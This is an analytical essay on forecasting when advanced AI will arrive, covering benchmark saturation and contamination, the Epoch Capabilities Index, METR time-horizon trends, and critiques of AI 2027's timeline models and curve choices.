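Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero by design. The foundation wants every version of its test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, and other designers have similar reasons to choose questions that current systems fail. Such questions are hard only relative to those systems. If the questions all depend on one ability those systems lack, scores can jump when a new system has it.

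Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Researchers then move on to a new test with low scores. Charts of recent benchmarks therefore show one steep rise after another, even if general ability is improving at a constant pace. But a low score at launch does not show that an ability is decades away either.

Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model's score on a security benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop could be because the new problems were harder, rather than because the model could no longer recall the answers.

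Keeping the questions secret prevents direct leaks, but AI companies can still train models on close imitations. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers from an earlier ARC test without naming the test or explaining that each number stood for a colour. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation believes that AI companies, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private questions no longer require much adaptation, so it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

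Contests openly encourage this kind of specialisation. According to Faisal, the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Entrants build programs for that one test, so the rise is poor evidence about AI in general. Contamination and specialisation make a trend too steep and a forecast too early if they increase over time, but they distort the slope much less if they inflate old and new scores equally.

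A high average can also hide unreliable performance. A score of 97% doesn't show whether a system always fails the same few questions or sometimes fails on any of them. Occasional failures matter for forecasts of AI that can work without supervision. If each step of a job has a 97% chance of success and errors are independent, a 20-step job succeeds only 54% of the time.

### One scale for many benchmarks

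Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets around the ceiling by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

`score = σ(α × (C − D))`

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

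Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmarks in common, but they can still be compared through intermediate models that share some benchmarks with each. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones continue the series.

The method uses neither release dates nor compute, so it does not build in a trend. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In a backtest, Ho and colleagues extended the line from September 2024 and slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They had deliberately picked a date that made forecasting hard, just before models that reason at length before answering appeared.

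A long series can also help researchers notice when progress speeds up. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, so Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt to look further.

The units are a bigger problem for a forecaster because the zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. A one-unit gain in capability therefore multiplies the odds of success on WinoGrande by about 2.7. This definition doesn't help a forecaster choose an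 arrival threshold. GPT-5 scores 2.65, but a forecaster can't tell from the scale whether an AI that could automate programming would score 4 or 8.

Ho and colleagues suggest converting capability into a time horizon, because the two correlate well (R² = 0.85):

`time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)`

This formula converts the 167-hour threshold to 3.74 units, which the best models would reach about two years after GPT-5. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone widens that estimate to a range of 1.6 to 2.4 years. The conversion is also subject to the measurement errors in the time horizons, and it extrapolates to month-long tasks from a line fitted to tasks that take minutes or hours.

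The method is also weak on the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates difficulty when nearly every model scores close to zero, because those scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests and judged such tests well beyond the abilities of the best models of late 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Faster progress may explain part of that result, but anyone who used the estimated difficulty as a threshold would probably have forecast too late a date.

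An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues' collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and a single number doesn't show, for example, that Anthropic's models are strong at coding but weak with images. In September 2026 Pixel Magazine compared two indices that ranked GPT-6 Astra differently. Epoch's, which by then combined more than 50 benchmarks and used a rescaled unit, put it clearly first with 169 points. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Whether a forecaster recorded a leap by OpenAI or no progress would therefore have depended on which index they used.

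### Benchmarks and gaps

AI 2027 tried to account for the difference between passing a benchmark and doing a job. Its preferred timelines method, "benchmarks and gaps", had four steps.

1. Forecast when AI would saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance.
2. From that date, extend the time horizon until AI could do well-specified software projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed.
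3. Add time for each remaining gap between that AI and a superhuman coder, such as handling larger and more complex codebases.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with research.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to how the forecasters handled RE-Bench. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, fitted a logistic curve to the same scores and let the data determine the ceiling. The result implied that AI had almost reached its maximum already, far below 1.5. The forecasters had instead set the ceiling at 2.0 by judgement. They reported that changing it to 1.75 or 2.25 made little difference, but both values are above the 1.5 they were waiting for. With a ceiling of 1.4, the date would have been never.

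titotal then found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve at all. Its 80% interval for saturation ran from early 2026 to early 2027. The forecasters had entered their own intervals, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Nikola Jurkovic. A reader of the write-up could easily have thought that the data produced the dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a forecaster should adjust a fitted result to account for other evidence. They also defended the ceiling, arguing that a fit that levelled off at about 0.5 could not be right because reference solutions to the RE-Bench problems already scored 1.0. They agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustments clear, and that dropping RE-Bench from the model might be better, since they had included it before METR published its time-horizon trend.

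The defence of the ceiling is convincing, because a forecaster should overrule a fitted limit that is lower than a score someone has already achieved. But accepting this defence also means accepting titotal's main point, that the saturation date was a judgement and the curve added little support for it.

The same is true of the gaps. By titotal's count, the point estimates came to about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the later ones, before accounting for help from AI. More than half of the total time was therefore based on direct guesses about AI systems that did not yet exist. Those guesses could be too short or too long. The forecast will also be too early if the list omits a gap, or too late if AI closes several gaps at once, because the method adds them one after another. With this method, forecasters at least state what they think a benchmark leaves out, which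 they don't do when they simply extrapolate the score.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasters usually worry that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation can also lead forecasters to underestimate progress. Extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks on which AI is already somewhat competent, but there is no trend to extend for tasks that AI cannot do at all. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks.

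Past forecasters often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the current kind. Erdil cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, including programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil warns that a straight line through today's poor scores in remote work and robotics might put success decades or centuries away. The 16-year extrapolation for ARC-AGI-3 is a small example of the same error.

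These examples show that the error happens, but not how often. Erdil chose them with hindsight from abilities that AI did gain, and a fair count would also include abilities that people expected but that AI still lacks.

As an alternative, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of compute and data is enough for any task people can do. AI developers already have comparable amounts for most tasks, so they lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one would take at most 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. Developers have so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP in total.

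Erdil then treats every tenfold increase between those amounts as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the roughly 15 remaining tenfold increases, which gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure is probably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

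This method can give a probability for abilities that no benchmark yet detects, but it relies on judgement at least as much as the RE-Bench forecast did. For example, lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^40 FLOP would raise the 20% to 30%, and no benchmark score could show which limit is closer to the truth.

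## Choosing the level that counts as arrival

Erdil's upper limit of 10^45 FLOP is a guess about how much compute is enough, and every forecast that extends a trend needs a similar guess. METR's chart shows how fast the time horizon has grown, but not the horizon at which an AI could replace a company's programmers. The forecaster has to add that level, usually by judgement.

### Six weeks or ten years

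Besides "benchmarks and gaps", AI 2027 had a simpler method that extended METR's trend directly to the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Each forecaster had to decide what 80% time horizon such an AI would have on METR's tasks. According to titotal, Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years.

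Ten years is 80 times as long as 1.5 months, or 6.3 doublings. The choice between the two thresholds therefore moves the date by 25 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by 44 months if it doubles every seven. The forecasters' central assumption was a doubling time of 4.5 months, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Under those assumptions, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold around the end of 2028 and Lifland's in the first half of 2031, not counting any speedup from AI's help with research.

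The disagreement matters less if growth is superexponential. In AI 2027's other curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the last doublings are short and the two thresholds are less than eight months apart.

Lifland chose a high threshold to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. The threshold therefore combines an estimate of how hard a superhuman coder's work is with a correction for METR's tasks being easier than that work. Readers who see only "10 years" can't tell how much of it is correction, so they can't adjust it when a researcher measures the difference in difficulty.

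A time horizon also doesn't measure cost, which is part of the definition, so the forecasters added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to its Automated Coder, and partly for this reason it now gives more weight to coding uplift.

### Work outside METR's suite

METR's tasks resemble a superhuman coder's work, but AGI forecasts cover much more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. It used benchmarks with public scores for many AI systems and at least rough estimates of how long the tasks take people, then fitted the same kind of curve as before. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the average slope from METR's own suite, which can produce large errors.

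Science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming had horizons close to those on METR's suite, at roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tests of computer use, where an AI has to work through websites and ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI notes that on one such test, OSWorld, people complete about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain much of this gap, since OSWorld's designers traced 75% of the failures they examined to them. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

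A threshold in hours means very little for work where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this isn't evidence about whether the model could do a 16-hour job.

SWE-Lancer is a more worrying case because it tests programming. It consists of freelance jobs whose prices should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer would need. But the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, still had no explanation for this.

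The broadest evidence on ordinary office work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and wrote up to two examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people experienced in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. The best models of spring 2024 met this standard on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%.

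Task length mattered far less in Mertens and colleagues' data than in METR's. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they reanalysed METR's original data. From a 60% success rate, that would bring the rate down to 53% in their data and 34% in METR's. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, because the drop in log-odds was almost as small for computer and mathematical jobs, at 0.29. They also calculate that errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to account for it. They suspect the difference arises because most of METR's tasks have definite right answers and many of their own don't.

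On a curve this flat, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate a forecaster requires. At 60% success it had reached about 1.5 hours in 2024, but at 80% it never exceeded about five minutes throughout the period. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the measure. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, while the failure rate fell at a rate that would halve it in 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues prefer to extrapolate the success rate, because when the curve is nearly flat, even a tiny improvement in that rate greatly lengthens the horizon.

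If the pace holds, they project that AI will do most of these tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time by 2030, and better than an average worker 78–91% of the time. They consider this a fast scenario. The tasks were also favourable to AI. GPT-4 had selected them as tasks where a language model could reduce the time needed by at least 10%, the instructions contained all the information needed, and no task involved opening files or going back and forth with a colleague.

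### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even within programming, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. An early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR also points out that most jobs have goals that no program can score.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined what automatic scoring misses. Researchers gave 18 real problems from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. They read 15 of the solutions and judged that none was fit to go into the project as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. Even the four solutions that had passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original jobs had taken people on average. These estimates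 are rough, and large, mature projects have unusually strict standards.

METR (2026) then ran a larger study with better judges: four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real software issues, and 47 human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After scaling, the AI systems still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

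METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automatic grader and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers, roughly a sevenfold difference. The exact figure is uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

Each AI system had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the systems are incapable of better work. Better instructions would probably fix many of the faults, and an AI company trying to automate its own programming would certainly make that effort. A forecaster who applies the full sevenfold correction to such a company may therefore set the threshold too high.

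### How often the AI has to succeed

A 50% success rate can be enough when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, as when a programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. Kwa argues that some other work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are harmful or hard to detect. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't halve the human work that remains. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and people will need longer to help each time.

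Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's formula for the curve can be solved for 99% as well:

`99% horizon = h × (1/99)^(1/β)`

The slope that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon also makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

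Nobody can check this figure with the current tasks. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Similar trends at different levels

METR replies to many of these worries that the trends look similar even where the levels differ. In 2025, computer use was about two years behind mathematics and software, but its horizons were growing at a similar rate. METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could measure a horizon. It also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%.

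If that is right, a gap between the test and the job adds a fixed delay.

| Gap | Size | Doublings | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's | 80-fold | 6.3 | 25 months | 44 months |
| Software to visual computer use | 40- to 100-fold | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months | 37 to 47 months |
| Automatic grader to maintainers | 7-fold | 2.8 | 11 months | 20 months |
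| 50% to 80% success | 5-fold | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 50% to 99% success, if the curve holds | 200-fold | 7.6 | 31 months | 54 months |

Adding up the rows would count some problems twice. For example, Lifland's threshold already allows for unrealistic tasks, and AI 2027 used 80% horizons from the start. Some gaps are also irrelevant to some forecasts, since an AI can write software without knowing how to make coffee.

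The evidence for equal growth rates is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. Tesla's self-driving system had a doubling time of about 20 months, and at that rate an 80-fold gap takes more than ten years to close. METR had very few other domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Benchmark designers may also favour problems they expect AI to improve on soon, which would make progress look more uniform than it is. This uncertainty about growth rates matters most for forecasts of full automation, because the date depends on when AI acquires the last necessary skill.

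The maintainers' reviews don't settle the question either. Their approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. The confidence interval for the difference in the horizon's doubling time ran from 158 months longer under maintainer review to two months shorter, which METR calls too wide to take seriously.

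### Which event the date refers to

People can also agree about a trend and disagree about what they are forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), one panel of experts gave median dates twenty years apart for two events. The median expert expected an AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. AGI was strictly defined as a commercially available AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

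The 2030 forecast is much later than the trend implies. In May 2026, during the survey, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take only 1.4 more doublings, or five to ten months at the usual rates.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey behind the 2047 median, has an even larger gap. It questioned 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The 1,714 who gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, had a median of 2047. A separate question about "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation, had 774 respondents and a median of 2116.

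Sarma and colleagues think the difference arises because full automation requires deployment as well as capability. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be close to doing every job. They suggest that the wording may be responsible. Before the question on full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question on machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

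A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the 69 years as the time between two real events. Even the estimates for machine intelligence alone depended heavily on the form of the question. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, although software can spread much faster. The distinction is still useful for reading other forecasts. AI 2027 forecast the earliest stage, a superhuman coder inside the leading company, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI that customers can buy. Prediction markets need a verifiable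 event, which Sarma and colleagues think usually makes the target narrower and the date earlier.

Forecasts also depend on political assumptions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but the group made this clear only in August 2026. Until then, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. The forecasters admitted that in practice they hadn't thought much about such delays, and that some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

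Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2029 if nobody slows development, and a 30% chance that governments or companies slow it enough to miss that date. The overall chance of an Automated Coder by then is 35%. Anyone who quotes the 50% without the condition makes the forecaster seem to expect it sooner than they do. The condition also makes the forecast harder to test, because after a deliberate slowdown nobody could observe when the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived.

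### Bounding a date without pinpointing it

Karnofsky accepted most of the objections to Cotra's Biological Anchors report but still found it useful. The method assumes that developers will create transformative AI through enormous amounts of trial-and-error training, which Karnofsky thought they almost certainly wouldn't do. It also treats compute as the only major obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, the method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky did not expect it to identify the most likely year for transformative AI.

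Karnofsky used the report's projections to work out which arrival dates would be surprising. One threshold near the top of what anybody might think necessary is training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a massive amount of computation to attempt even once. The report projected that developers could afford this by 2060, when they would have had about 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and put the chance that it would at 50%, though anything from 25% to 75% seemed reasonable. Karnofsky's estimate was two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036, but Karnofsky had little sympathy for figures above 50% for 2036, because every argument for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right.

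One reader replied that the argument for a late date also depends on several assumptions, such as nobody finding a way to break the important tasks into shorter ones or a method that learns from less data. The response was that a person in 1970 or 1990 could have listed just as many possible routes to advanced AI. The early bound therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof. The late bound is firmer, since it starts from an amount of compute, but it can still fail if developers can't get the right training data or if some skills can't be learned by trial and error.

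The same approach suits time horizons. A forecaster can treat 1.5 months and 10 years as low and high estimates instead of choosing between them. If the doubling time stays constant at AI 2027's central value, this gives a window from around the end of 2028 to the first half of 2031, which is fairly narrow given that the estimates differ 80-fold. The date could be earlier if an AI can take over the work before its horizon reaches 1.5 months, or later if the job requires a skill that METR's tasks don't test.

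## Choosing the curve and the stretch of data

The window from late 2028 to 2031 assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth like this is a straight line, while superexponential growth bends upward. Growth can also slow, with each doubling taking longer than the last, or level off as the quantity nears a ceiling.

These curves are hard to tell apart early on. All three columns in the table start from AI 2027's central values, which are a 15-minute horizon at 80% success and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

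| Months later | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 35 min | 1 h 55 min |
| 24 | 5.6 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 18 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (5 working years) |
| 45 | 39 hours | 256 hours | infinite |

After one year, the highest curve is 38% above the lowest. Kwa, writing for METR, puts the usual error bars for a single system at about a factor of two in each direction, so no one could tell from a year of data which curve AI was following. After three years, the highest curve is about 550 times the lowest.

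### Four curves that fit equally well

METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 better than the alternatives. A straight line in minutes fitted much worse, as did a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve. Horizons have shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously, as they do with early benchmark scores. titotal, otherwise a severe critic of AI timeline models, agrees with avoiding a more complex curve, since 11 data points are far too few to fit one with six or more parameters.

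That comparison covers six years, whereas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, looked mainly at the newer systems and found that the data did not settle which curve to use. Moss used an item-response model in which the ability of AI systems follows a chosen path over time. A straight path in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Moss compared it with a quadratic path, which accelerates, a power law, which can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating path, which levels off at a ceiling.

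All four models fitted about equally well. On a standard test of how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting, their scores differed by at most about six points, and their errors in predicting success were nearly identical. But they gave very different dates. The table shows Moss's average date for each crossing at 50% success, with the 95% credible interval in brackets.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
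| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight (exponential horizon) | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss included 125 years as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The average dates from the straight and quadratic paths differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster picks a path, and it understates even that uncertainty because Moss treats the human times as exact.

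METR researchers replied that their data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would fit the early years badly. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the model to all the data, and the predictive scores were even closer together, within about three points of each other. But no single smooth curve fit the whole period well, because the trend has a visible kink in 2024.

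Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date and estimated that date from the data. The estimate hardly differed from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date. This is a problem for AI 2027, whose superexponential curve also becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Errors in level and errors in shape

Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. An AI with an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length has a lower chance on a random task of that length, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. (At 50% the two effects cancel.) For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random tasks. METR's published figure was about 15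 minutes.

METR researchers replied that they fit their curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so their figure is already close to the figure for a randomly chosen task. Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's method describes only average tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The statistician suspected that Moss's model had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Barry's later tests also mostly raised the 80% horizons, so the claim of a tenfold overstatement is probably wrong.

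Even if it were right, it would change the forecasts less than one might expect. For one of the newest systems in the data, Moss's two figures were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes. That 22-fold gap is 4.5 doublings, or 19 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. In Moss's own forecasts for a 125-year horizon at 80% success, switching from average tasks to random ones delays the date by 20 months on the straight path and 10 months on the quadratic path. Switching from the quadratic path to the straight one delays it by 34 to 44 months, and switching to the saturating path delays it more or less forever.

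An error in level shifts a forecast by the same number of doublings wherever the threshold is, while the effect of an error in shape grows with the distance to the threshold. When the threshold is near, the two errors have similar effects. For a one-month horizon at 80% success, the 22-fold gap moves Moss's dates by 11 to 20 months, and the change of path moves them by 12 to 21 months.

### A curve that reaches infinity

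AI 2027's forecasters gave roughly 40% of their probability to their superexponential curve. They described its 10% rule only in words, and titotal worked out the formula. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The second doubling takes T0 × (1 − α), the third takes T0 × (1 − α)², and so on. The first n doublings add up to:

`t = (T0/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)`

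Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

`n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)`

The horizon is H0 × 2^n, which simplifies to:

`H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))`

Because the exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 0.1), the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks, and it becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero at t = T0/α. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and α is 0.1, that happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. By then, the exponential with the same start has reached a horizon of only a month and a half of work.

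The date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the arrival threshold. titotal finds this suspicious, since an AI that could barely do a nanosecond of work would reach any threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested the forecasters' simulation by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This adds about 36 doublings, which would delay an exponential by more than 13 years. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

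The forecasters reply that the doubling time depends on the AI's level of ability rather than the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. On their curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond test well, but it does not explain why α should be 10%.

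The time until the curve reaches infinity is inversely proportional to α, so an α of 5% would give 90 months and an α of 15% would give 30. Yet the original model varied the first doubling time between 2.5 and 9 months (an 80% interval) and kept α fixed. The caption of a chart published with the scenario gave α as 15%. The forecasters later allowed for uncertainty in α.

Their main reason for expecting superexponential growth follows from the definition of a time horizon. An AI so much better than people that it succeeded at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length would have no finite 80% horizon. An exponentially growing horizon is finite at every date, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential if such an AI is ever to arrive. Kwa calls this a good argument.

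The argument has a gap, which AI 2027's original write-up acknowledged. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds at a task, not on whether it outperforms people, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. An AI could therefore outperform people at every task length and still succeed less than 80% of the time on very long projects. Its time horizon would then be huge but finite, so an exponential trend could reach it.

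Even a sound version of the argument would not establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached a year and only then speed up, which would not affect a forecast with a one-month threshold. The forecasters argue for an earlier speedup because long projects all draw on similar skills, such as planning, dividing up work and catching mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills for month-long projects should find two-month projects only slightly harder. By the 10% rule, going from one month to two takes 37% less time than going from one day to two.

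titotal thinks the opposite is at least as plausible. An amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long project needs someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Neither side has measurements, since METR's suite stops at 30 hours.

More than one accelerating curve fits the past data. When titotal fitted the forecasters' formula to METR's results, the best-fitting α was 8.4%, close to their guess. But titotal's own accelerating formula, also with three adjustable numbers, fitted just as closely. By 2030 the forecasters' formula gives an infinite horizon, while titotal's gives a few months. titotal also found that the full AI 2027 model matched past horizons poorly, though this was partly due to a coding error in how the model added AI's help with research.

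According to Kwa's account for METR, changing the AI Futures Model's equivalent of α can by itself move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. This 22-year range depends on how hard it is to get from months of work to years of work, and it can remain even if a modeller adds detail to every other part of the forecast.

### Which years to fit

A forecaster who chooses an exponential still has to decide which years of data to use. METR reported doubling times for three periods when it revised its task suite in January 2026. The last column applies the revised doubling times to growth in the time horizon from 5 to 167 hours.

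| Systems released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Time from 5 to 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 33 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 15 months |

A forecaster counting from December 2025 would get autumn 2028 from the whole series and early 2027 from the systems released since 2024. Choosing the later starting year cuts the doubling time by more than half, which is a far bigger effect than ErnestScribbler found from errors in the human times.

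The case for a faster trend developed gradually. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the growth rate since 2023, excluding the shortest tasks, was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and about 210 for the long run. Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump was possible, perhaps to an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were expanding their training quickly.

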